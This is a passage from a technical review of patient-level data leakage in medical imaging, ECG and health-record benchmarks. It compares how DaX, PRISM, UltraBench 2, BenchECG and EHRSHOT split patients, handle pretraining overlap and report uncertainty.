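The repairs differ in what they do to the data and to earlier results:

| Repair | Amount of data | Label mix | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move overlapping test records into training | Training grows, test shrinks | The test set loses patients with many records | Old models can be scored again on the remaining cases |
| Drop overlapping records from the test set | Test shrinks | The same change in the test set | The same |
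| Drop test patients from training | Training shrinks | The test set stays the same | The test set is the same, but models need retraining |
| Split again by patient | All records stay in use | The designer can balance it | Not comparable, and models need retraining |
| Collect a new test set | Needs new labelled data | Depends on the new source | Not comparable, but old models can take the new test |

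Old models need retraining after a new split because the new test set may include patients they trained on. Moving overlapping cases out of the test set, or dropping them, leaves only test patients who were never in the old training set, so anyone with a model's saved predictions can calculate a fair score within minutes. Developers who used the old validation set to choose a model should also check that this set shares no patients with the remaining test cases.

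Removing overlapping data from training, as Lu and colleagues did for the 12-in-1 model, keeps the test set intact. Ramos and colleagues also recommend removing overlap from training where possible and from the test set otherwise. But changing the training set requires every developer to retrain, which is unrealistic for a benchmark with hundreds of published results.

Splitting again gives the designer the most control over the label mix. In *Less Is More*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that 765 lesions had images in more than one part of an earlier split of HAM10000, so they divided the images again by lesion. The new parts have 7,006, 1,504 and 1,503 images, and melanoma makes up 11.1% of each. They also recorded a hash of the assignments so that other researchers can confirm they have the same split.

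To repair Fitzpatrick17k, Abhishek and colleagues kept one image from each group of duplicates, discarded whole groups with conflicting labels, and removed images that did not show skin, such as pictures of plants and animals. This cut the collection from 16,577 images to 11,394. They then created separate validation and test sets, because the original benchmark had used one set for both. Accuracy rose from 20.2% to 24.1% on a random test set but fell from 26.7% to 4.7% on images that a dermatologist had verified. Neither difference measures the effect of the duplicates, because the training data, test data and training settings had all changed.

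For a benchmark with many published results, the best first step is probably to release a list of the clean test cases and ask developers to score their existing models on those cases. A new patient-level split can then replace the old one for future work. If the clean cases are too few or too unusual, as they may be in DermaMNIST, only a new test set will solve the problem.

### What an audit can't show without identifiers

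Image searches can prove that two records overlap, but not that two different-looking records come from different people. In Nickparvar, 1,399 of the 1,600 test images have no recoverable patient identifier. The overlap for the whole test set could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if none of these images shares a patient with the training set, to 99%, if all of them do. The 95.5% figure applies only to the 201 traceable images, and nothing in the audit shows that the others are similar.

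A reported overlap of zero can also mean that nobody could check for it. Zhang and colleagues found no patients shared between their test sets and the small image patches from the web used to train several models. Those patches have no patient identifiers, so the researchers describe their figures as a lower bound.

Even when a dataset includes identifiers, they may not identify patients. HAM10000 labels images by lesion, so a split by lesion can still put two lesions from one patient on opposite sides. SIPaKMeD labels images by microscope field, and one patient may have several fields. Ghosh and colleagues point out that splitting by patient could reveal further leakage that their experiments couldn't measure.

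Identifiers can also be wrong. Some of the 233 patient codes in the figshare brain scans differ only in a final letter. Li and Oluwadare calculated that if these codes belong to the same people, there are only 209 patients, and some of them appear in more than one official fold. The dataset's author advised treating the codes as separate people, but the original hospital files weren't available to confirm this. Leaving out the 734 doubtful slices gave a gap of 5.0 points for ResNet-50, compared with 4.3 for the full set, so the main finding holds whether or not those codes are separate people.

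For cases where the training data are secret, Zhang and colleagues suggest another test, which treats a simple classifier's ability to identify patients from a model's features as a sign of contamination. This ability is weak evidence, because patients look different from one another and an encoder can separate people it has never trained on. The test can also miss leakage. Ghosh and colleagues removed 82% of the information about microscope fields that a simple classifier could extract from their models' features, and the advantage of the leaky split stayed the same. The only reliable evidence is therefore a record of which patient each image came from.

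## How published medical benchmarks split patients and count tasks

To judge a published benchmark, a reader can count its tasks and sources, find out which unit its designers kept together when splitting the data, and check whether pretraining included the test patients. Five medical evaluations differ widely on these points. *DaX* tests models on scanned tissue slides. *Large-scale Multi-sequence Pretraining for Generalizable MRI Analysis in Versatile Clinical Applications* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests an MRI model called PRISM. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for ultrasound, and *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) presents one for ECGs. EHRSHOT is a benchmark of electronic health records from Stanford Medicine.

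| | DaX | PRISM | UltraBench 2 | BenchECG | EHRSHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 161 | 44 | 21 | 10 | 15 |
| Named datasets | 44 | 34 | 12 | 8, one only for training | 1 |
| Source families, at most | 33 | 33 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Patients | 28,182, some probably counted twice | Not stated | 8,654 | 421,171, with 187,401 in the test datasets | 6,739 |
| Unit kept together | Patient | Scanning session in OASIS 3, mostly not stated elsewhere | Patient, where identifiers exist | As in published splits, where these exist | Patient |
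| One partition for all tasks | No, separate folds for each task | Not stated | Yes, except for two fetal tasks | Two tasks train and test on different datasets | Yes |
| Pretraining patients excluded | For DaX, by dataset; not stated for its rivals | By dataset, for 30 tasks | No, but known overlap is listed | Yes, by rule | Unclear |
| Average allows for shared sources | No | No | Only in the error bars | No | There is only one source |

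### DaX: tasks made from dataset metadata

DaX's developers collected 44 datasets with clinical information about each patient and turned the usable fields into tasks. They removed ambiguous entries, merged equivalent labels and dropped tasks with too few samples. The number of tasks from a dataset therefore depends on how much clinical information came with the slides, rather than on how many patients it has.

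Tasks are spread very unevenly across patients. Two datasets, PANDA and IMP, have 53% of the patients but supply one task each. The Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), an American cancer project, supplies 43 tasks, or 27% of the total, and its largest dataset has 1,061 patients. Nine of the 43 tasks use the same group of at most 94 people with colon cancer. A lung-screening trial supplies 13 tasks from about 400 patients. These include both tumour stage and substage, although the substage determines the stage.

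CPTAC also appears under 12 dataset names, two of which pool several types of cancer. The benchmark's total of 28,182 patients exactly equals the sum of the largest patient count in each of the 44 datasets, so it seems to count patients in the pooled datasets twice. If the largest pooled dataset includes everyone in the other 11, the true total is about 27,000. This error is small, and the uneven number of tasks per patient matters much more for an average over tasks.

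For each task, the developers divide the patients into five parts. Each part serves in turn as the test set, with each of the other four used once as the validation set, which gives 20 runs. The folds differ from task to task. This is harmless while the encoders stay frozen, but fine-tuning one encoder on all 161 tasks would first require a single patient split shared by all of them.

The significance tests probably exaggerate how many differences between models are significant. On each task, a model's ranking score is the number of other models it significantly outperforms in paired tests over the 20 runs. But the runs use only five different test sets, with four runs on each. If the differences between two models had a correlation of 0.8 within a test set, the 20 runs would provide about as much information as six independent ones. This affects all 34 models in the comparison, so it probably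 doesn't favour DaX.

The developers pretrained DaX on 104,569 slides from three collections, none of which supplies a test dataset. They don't rule out overlap between the test datasets and the rival models' pretraining data. Such overlap would tend to help the rivals, so it can't explain why DaX has the highest average.

### PRISM: 44 tasks and three degrees of exposure

PRISM's 44 tasks include diagnosing disease, outlining organs and tumours, aligning scans, estimating age and writing reports. Eight of the 34 named datasets appear more than once and supply 18 of the tasks. ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, supplies three: the stage of the disease, its progression and the patient's age. A less obvious link is that the knee dataset OAI-ZIB comes from OAI, which is also on the list.

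Some of this reuse is harmless. Qiu and colleagues used 42 of the 60 scans in the ATLAS dataset to train a model that outlines liver tumours. They used all 60 to test a different model, which outlines the whole liver and had been fine-tuned on another dataset. The two tasks share patients but use separately fine-tuned models, and PRISM's pretraining did not include ATLAS.

The split of OASIS 3, a collection of brain scans, is a bigger concern. Qiu and colleagues divided it 70:10:20 by scanning session, so one person's sessions can end up in both the training and test parts. For a test session from someone with three sessions, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training part. The tasks are to identify the stage of Alzheimer's disease and to estimate age, and both are easier if the model recognises a brain from training. PRISM's average error for age was 2.3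 years on OASIS 3 and 3.4 years on another collection, OpenBHB, but this difference isn't clear evidence of leakage because OpenBHB includes many younger people.

Qiu and colleagues sort the tasks by their relation to the pretraining data, which is a useful practice with one confusing label:

| Group | Tasks | Relation to pretraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 14 | The dataset's training data were in both |
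| Independent | 24 | The dataset was in fine-tuning only |
| External | 6 | The task's dataset was in neither |

The "held-out" group had the most contact with the dataset, though a reader could easily take the term to mean that the model had none.

Comparing the groups is one way to check whether exposure increased the benefit of pretraining. Qiu and colleagues compared PRISM with the same network trained from scratch. In disease grading, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points on the four held-out datasets and 2.2 on the two independent ones. In scan alignment, it raised the Dice score by 3.2 points on the held-out dataset and 0.5 on the independent one. The held-out datasets therefore gained less in grading but more in alignment, and there are too few datasets to separate the effect of exposure from differences in difficulty.

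PRISM may have been pretrained on the test patients from one held-out dataset. The hospital that supplied the main private knee dataset contributed 10,000 cases, and the list of pretraining data also includes 10,000 cases from it. Unless the roughly 220 knee-diagnosis test cases are in addition to those 10,000, PRISM had already trained on their scans. Such overlap seems less likely for the prostate dataset PI-CAI, because pretraining used 1,000 of its 1,500 cases, the same number as in its training split.

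PRISM came first on 39 of the 44 tasks (89%). Drawing several tasks from the same dataset barely affects this result, because the five losses were on five different datasets, four of which supply only one task each. If each dataset counts once and the majority of its tasks decides the winner, PRISM wins on 29 of 33 datasets (88%).

### UltraBench 2: patient splits where identifiers exist

Seven of the 12 datasets in UltraBench 2 supply 16 of its 21 tasks. For instance, the breast dataset BUS-BRA supplies three: outlining a tumour, deciding whether it is malignant and naming its type. All three use the same patient-level split.

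Radhachandran and colleagues split by patient wherever they had identifiers, and they point out where they didn't. PSFHS, a dataset of images showing the pelvis and the baby's head during labour, has 1,358 images from 1,124 patients but doesn't link images to patients. If the images were split at random, between 17% and 25% of the test images would come from patients who also had images in the training set, depending on how the 234 extra images are distributed among patients. For two other datasets without identifiers, they kept the official split. They also discarded surplus training images instead of moving them into the test set, which might have contained other images of the same patients.

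A limit on training data caused the benchmark's one clear conflict between tasks. Radhachandran and colleagues allow at most 1,000 training examples per task to keep the benchmark difficult. One task in the Fetal Planes dataset is to identify which part of the fetus or mother an image shows, and the other is to identify the view in brain images. For each task separately, they moved whole patients from training to test until 1,000 training images remained.

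Assuming the average number of images per patient, the brain task has about 350 training patients and the other task about 145. Even if all 145 were among the 350, roughly 200 patients would be in both the brain task's training set and the other task's test set. The designers warn users not to pool the two tasks, but a developer who trains one encoder on the whole benchmark could easily miss the warning.

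UltraBench 2 handles uncertainty better than the other evaluations here. It reports four averages, one for each combination of classification or outlining with disease-related or other targets. The standard error of an average combines two sources of variation:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{5} + \sigma_{\text{boot}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the average over five training runs. To get $\sigma_{\text{boot}}$, the designers resample each dataset's test patients 2,000 times, using the same draw for all of its tasks. Where a dataset has no patient identifiers, they have to resample single images instead, so some error bars may be too narrow.

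Resampling also fails when the test set is tiny. The fatty liver disease task has 11 test patients. When only its final layer was trained, the UltraSam model classified all 11 correctly in every run, for a score of 1.000 with a standard error of 0.000, although an exact 95% interval for the accuracy would run from about 72% to 100%. When Radhachandran and colleagues left this task out of the results for fully fine-tuned models, UltraSam fell from eighth to fourteenth in its category.

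Like NeuralBench, UltraBench 2 keeps results with pretraining overlap and marks them. Excluding them would have left little to compare. Six of the seven ultrasound models with known pretraining datasets had trained on the heart dataset CAMUS. Three other models have undisclosed pretraining datasets.

The marks matter most for non-disease classification, which the model URFM leads. All three tasks in this category come from CAMUS and Fetal Planes, and URFM had trained on both. Its larger version scored 0.930 on the main Fetal Planes task, compared with 0.868 for the best model without known overlap. But it scored 0.653 on CAMUS, below a general-purpose model's 0.701, and another model pretrained on Fetal Planes scored 0.823 on the main Fetal Planes task. Having trained on a dataset therefore doesn't by itself predict which model does well on it.

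### BenchECG: few tasks and a strict pretraining rule

BenchECG has ten tasks, chosen to cover different signals and abilities. They include classifying heart rhythms, finding individual heartbeats, detecting pauses in breathing during sleep and predicting death. It uses one diagnostic task and an age task from PTB-XL instead of the usual four label tasks, which avoids much of the repetition among those labels.

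More than half of BenchECG's 421,171 patients (233,770) come from CODE-15%, a Brazilian dataset that the benchmark uses only for training. Another 161,352 come from the American dataset MIMIC-IV-ECG. The other six datasets have about 26,000 people between them, and one has only 20.

Lunelli and colleagues ask that no model in the comparison be pretrained on any of the evaluation datasets. This rule is simple to apply and keeps every test patient in those datasets out of pretraining, but it excludes many models. None of the five pretrained encoders that Berger and colleagues compared would qualify, judging by the size of their pretraining data, which exactly matches that of MIMIC-IV-ECG.

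The rule exempts CODE-15% because many models have already been trained on it. xECG, the designers' own model, was trained on the larger collection that contains CODE-15%. For the age and survival tasks, models are trained on CODE-15% but tested on other datasets, so this overlap isn't leakage. It could still give an advantage to models already trained on the Brazilian data.

The BenchECG score is the plain mean of the ten task scores, so tasks on which models differ widely affect the ranking most. After fine-tuning, all the pretrained models were within 0.008 AUROC of each other on PTB-XL, a difference that can change the overall score by at most 0.0008. On the sleep task, xECG scored 0.932 and the next-best pretrained model scored 0.702, partly because the other pretrained models could process only ten seconds at a time. That gap adds 0.023 to xECG's overall lead over that model, although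 the sleep dataset has only 70 recordings.

The significance tests use five training runs with different random seeds and the same test patients. On a rhythm task from a dataset of 44 people, xECG scored an F1 (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.677 and a rival model scored 0.644, with p = 0.040. This is evidence that xECG would probably score higher again after retraining, but not that it would score higher on other people, which could be tested by resampling patients.

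### EHRSHOT: many predictions from one patient

A health record is a list of dated events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Unlike an image, it can supply a new example at almost any moment in a patient's life. Each example in EHRSHOT therefore specifies a patient, a task and a prediction time, and the model may use only events up to that time.

A single hospital stay produces examples for several tasks:

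| Prediction time | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| End of the day of admission | A stay of at least seven days; transfer to intensive care |
| End of the day of discharge | Readmission within 30 days; a first diagnosis of any of six diseases within a year |
| Just before each of five kinds of blood test result | Whether the result is normal, or how abnormal it is |
| 24 hours before a chest X-ray report | Which of 14 findings the report contains |

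A patient with three stays of several days can supply up to 27 examples from admission and discharge alone, and each relevant blood test adds another.

These examples can share an outcome. Suppose a patient leaves hospital in February, June and October and is first diagnosed with high blood pressure in December. All three discharges are positive examples for that task because the same diagnosis follows each within a year. If the February discharge were in the training part and the June discharge in the test part, a model could learn this patient's outcome in training and then be tested on it. EHRSHOT prevents this by dividing its 6,739 patients once, for all 15 tasks, into 2,295 for training, 2,232 for validation and 2,212 for testing.

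The designers also corrected the order of events, because splitting by patient can't stop a model from using information that wasn't available at the prediction time. They moved billing codes to the end of each visit, so that a model predicting on the day of admission can't use codes for the whole stay. They also moved events stamped at midnight to 11:59 p.m. the same day, because an event recorded with only a date would otherwise seem to precede everything else that day.

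The method of choosing patients increased the overlap between tasks. The designers aimed for at least 128 positive patients per task in each of the three parts. They went through the tasks one at a time and preferred patients already chosen for an earlier task. This kept the cohort small, but it means the 15 scores depend on many of the same patients.

CLMBR-T-base, a model that Stanford released with the EHRSHOT benchmark, trained on 2.57 million of the 3.67 million patients in the hospital's database. EHRSHOT's patients come from the same database, which has its own training, validation and test parts in proportions of 70:15:15. If EHRSHOT's test patients all come from the database's validation and test parts, the model never trained on them. If they had been drawn at random from the whole database, about 1,550 of the 2,212 test patients would have been in the pretraining data.

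The designers selected patients separately for each part, which is consistent with the safer arrangement but doesn't prove it. A list matching EHRSHOT's parts to the database's parts would settle the question.

Even if no patient appears in both the pretraining and test data, the two sets share Stanford's laboratories, coding habits and treatment routines, so the scores apply only to new patients there. Users also can't test the model on a later period, because the designers shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount to protect privacy.

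### Keeping official splits or splitting again

Official splits let researchers compare new scores with published ones, but only if the test patients stay the same. Qiu and colleagues aimed to keep official splits but had to change several. They had no labels for the official test set of the knee dataset MRNet, so they tested on the 120 official validation cases. For OAI, they followed an earlier study's split but swapped its validation and test sets. Their scores on both datasets therefore come from different patients than the original test scores do.

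A new split can also put patients from a model's pretraining data into the test set. Qiu and colleagues avoided this for a brain-tumour dataset by using the split published with a rival model, BrainSegFounder.

Official splits from different datasets can still conflict. For example, a patient may be in OAI's training set and OAI-ZIB's test set because nobody designed the two splits together. An official split may also separate images rather than patients. DaX's developers made new folds for every task instead of relying on official splits, which kept their method consistent but made their scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

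The worst outcome is for a benchmark to lose comparability with published scores and still split patients inconsistently across tasks. UltraBench 2 started from the official Fetal Planes split, but limiting the training data moved most patients into the test set, so its scores were no longer comparable with published ones. Using a single patient partition for both tasks would then have had little downside. A training pool with about a third of the patients would contain 1,000 brain images and about 4,000 images in total. The main task could train on 1,000 of those and leave the rest unused. Its test set would shrink from 11,400 images to about 8,400, and no patient would be in the training set for one task and the test set for the other.

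A reasonable policy is to keep an official split if it separates patients and doesn't conflict with another task, and otherwise to make a new one for the whole source family. Running a few existing models on both the old and new splits would show readers how much the change matters. Designers should also publish the list of split assignments. Radhachandran and colleagues note that even code with a fixed random seed may produce a different split on another computer or software version.

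### A specimen disclosure statement

A benchmark can answer all these questions in one paragraph. Here is how such a statement could read for UltraBench 2:

UltraBench 2 has 21 tasks from 12 public datasets, with 8,654 patients. Seven of the datasets supply 16 of the tasks. The benchmark splits data by patient wherever identifiers exist. Patient overlap could not be checked in GBCU, PSFHS or TN3K, and MMOTU-2D keeps its official split. Tasks from the same dataset share one split, except for the two Fetal Planes tasks. A training patient in one of these may be a test patient in the other, so training a shared model on both could expose it to test patients. UltraBench 2 does not exclude models that were trained on its datasets. It lists known overlap for seven ultrasound models, but overlap is unknown for EchoCare, TinyUSFM and USFM, and nobody can audit DINOv3's training data. Each category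 score is an unweighted mean over tasks, so datasets with several tasks carry more weight. The score's standard error accounts for test patients shared between tasks.
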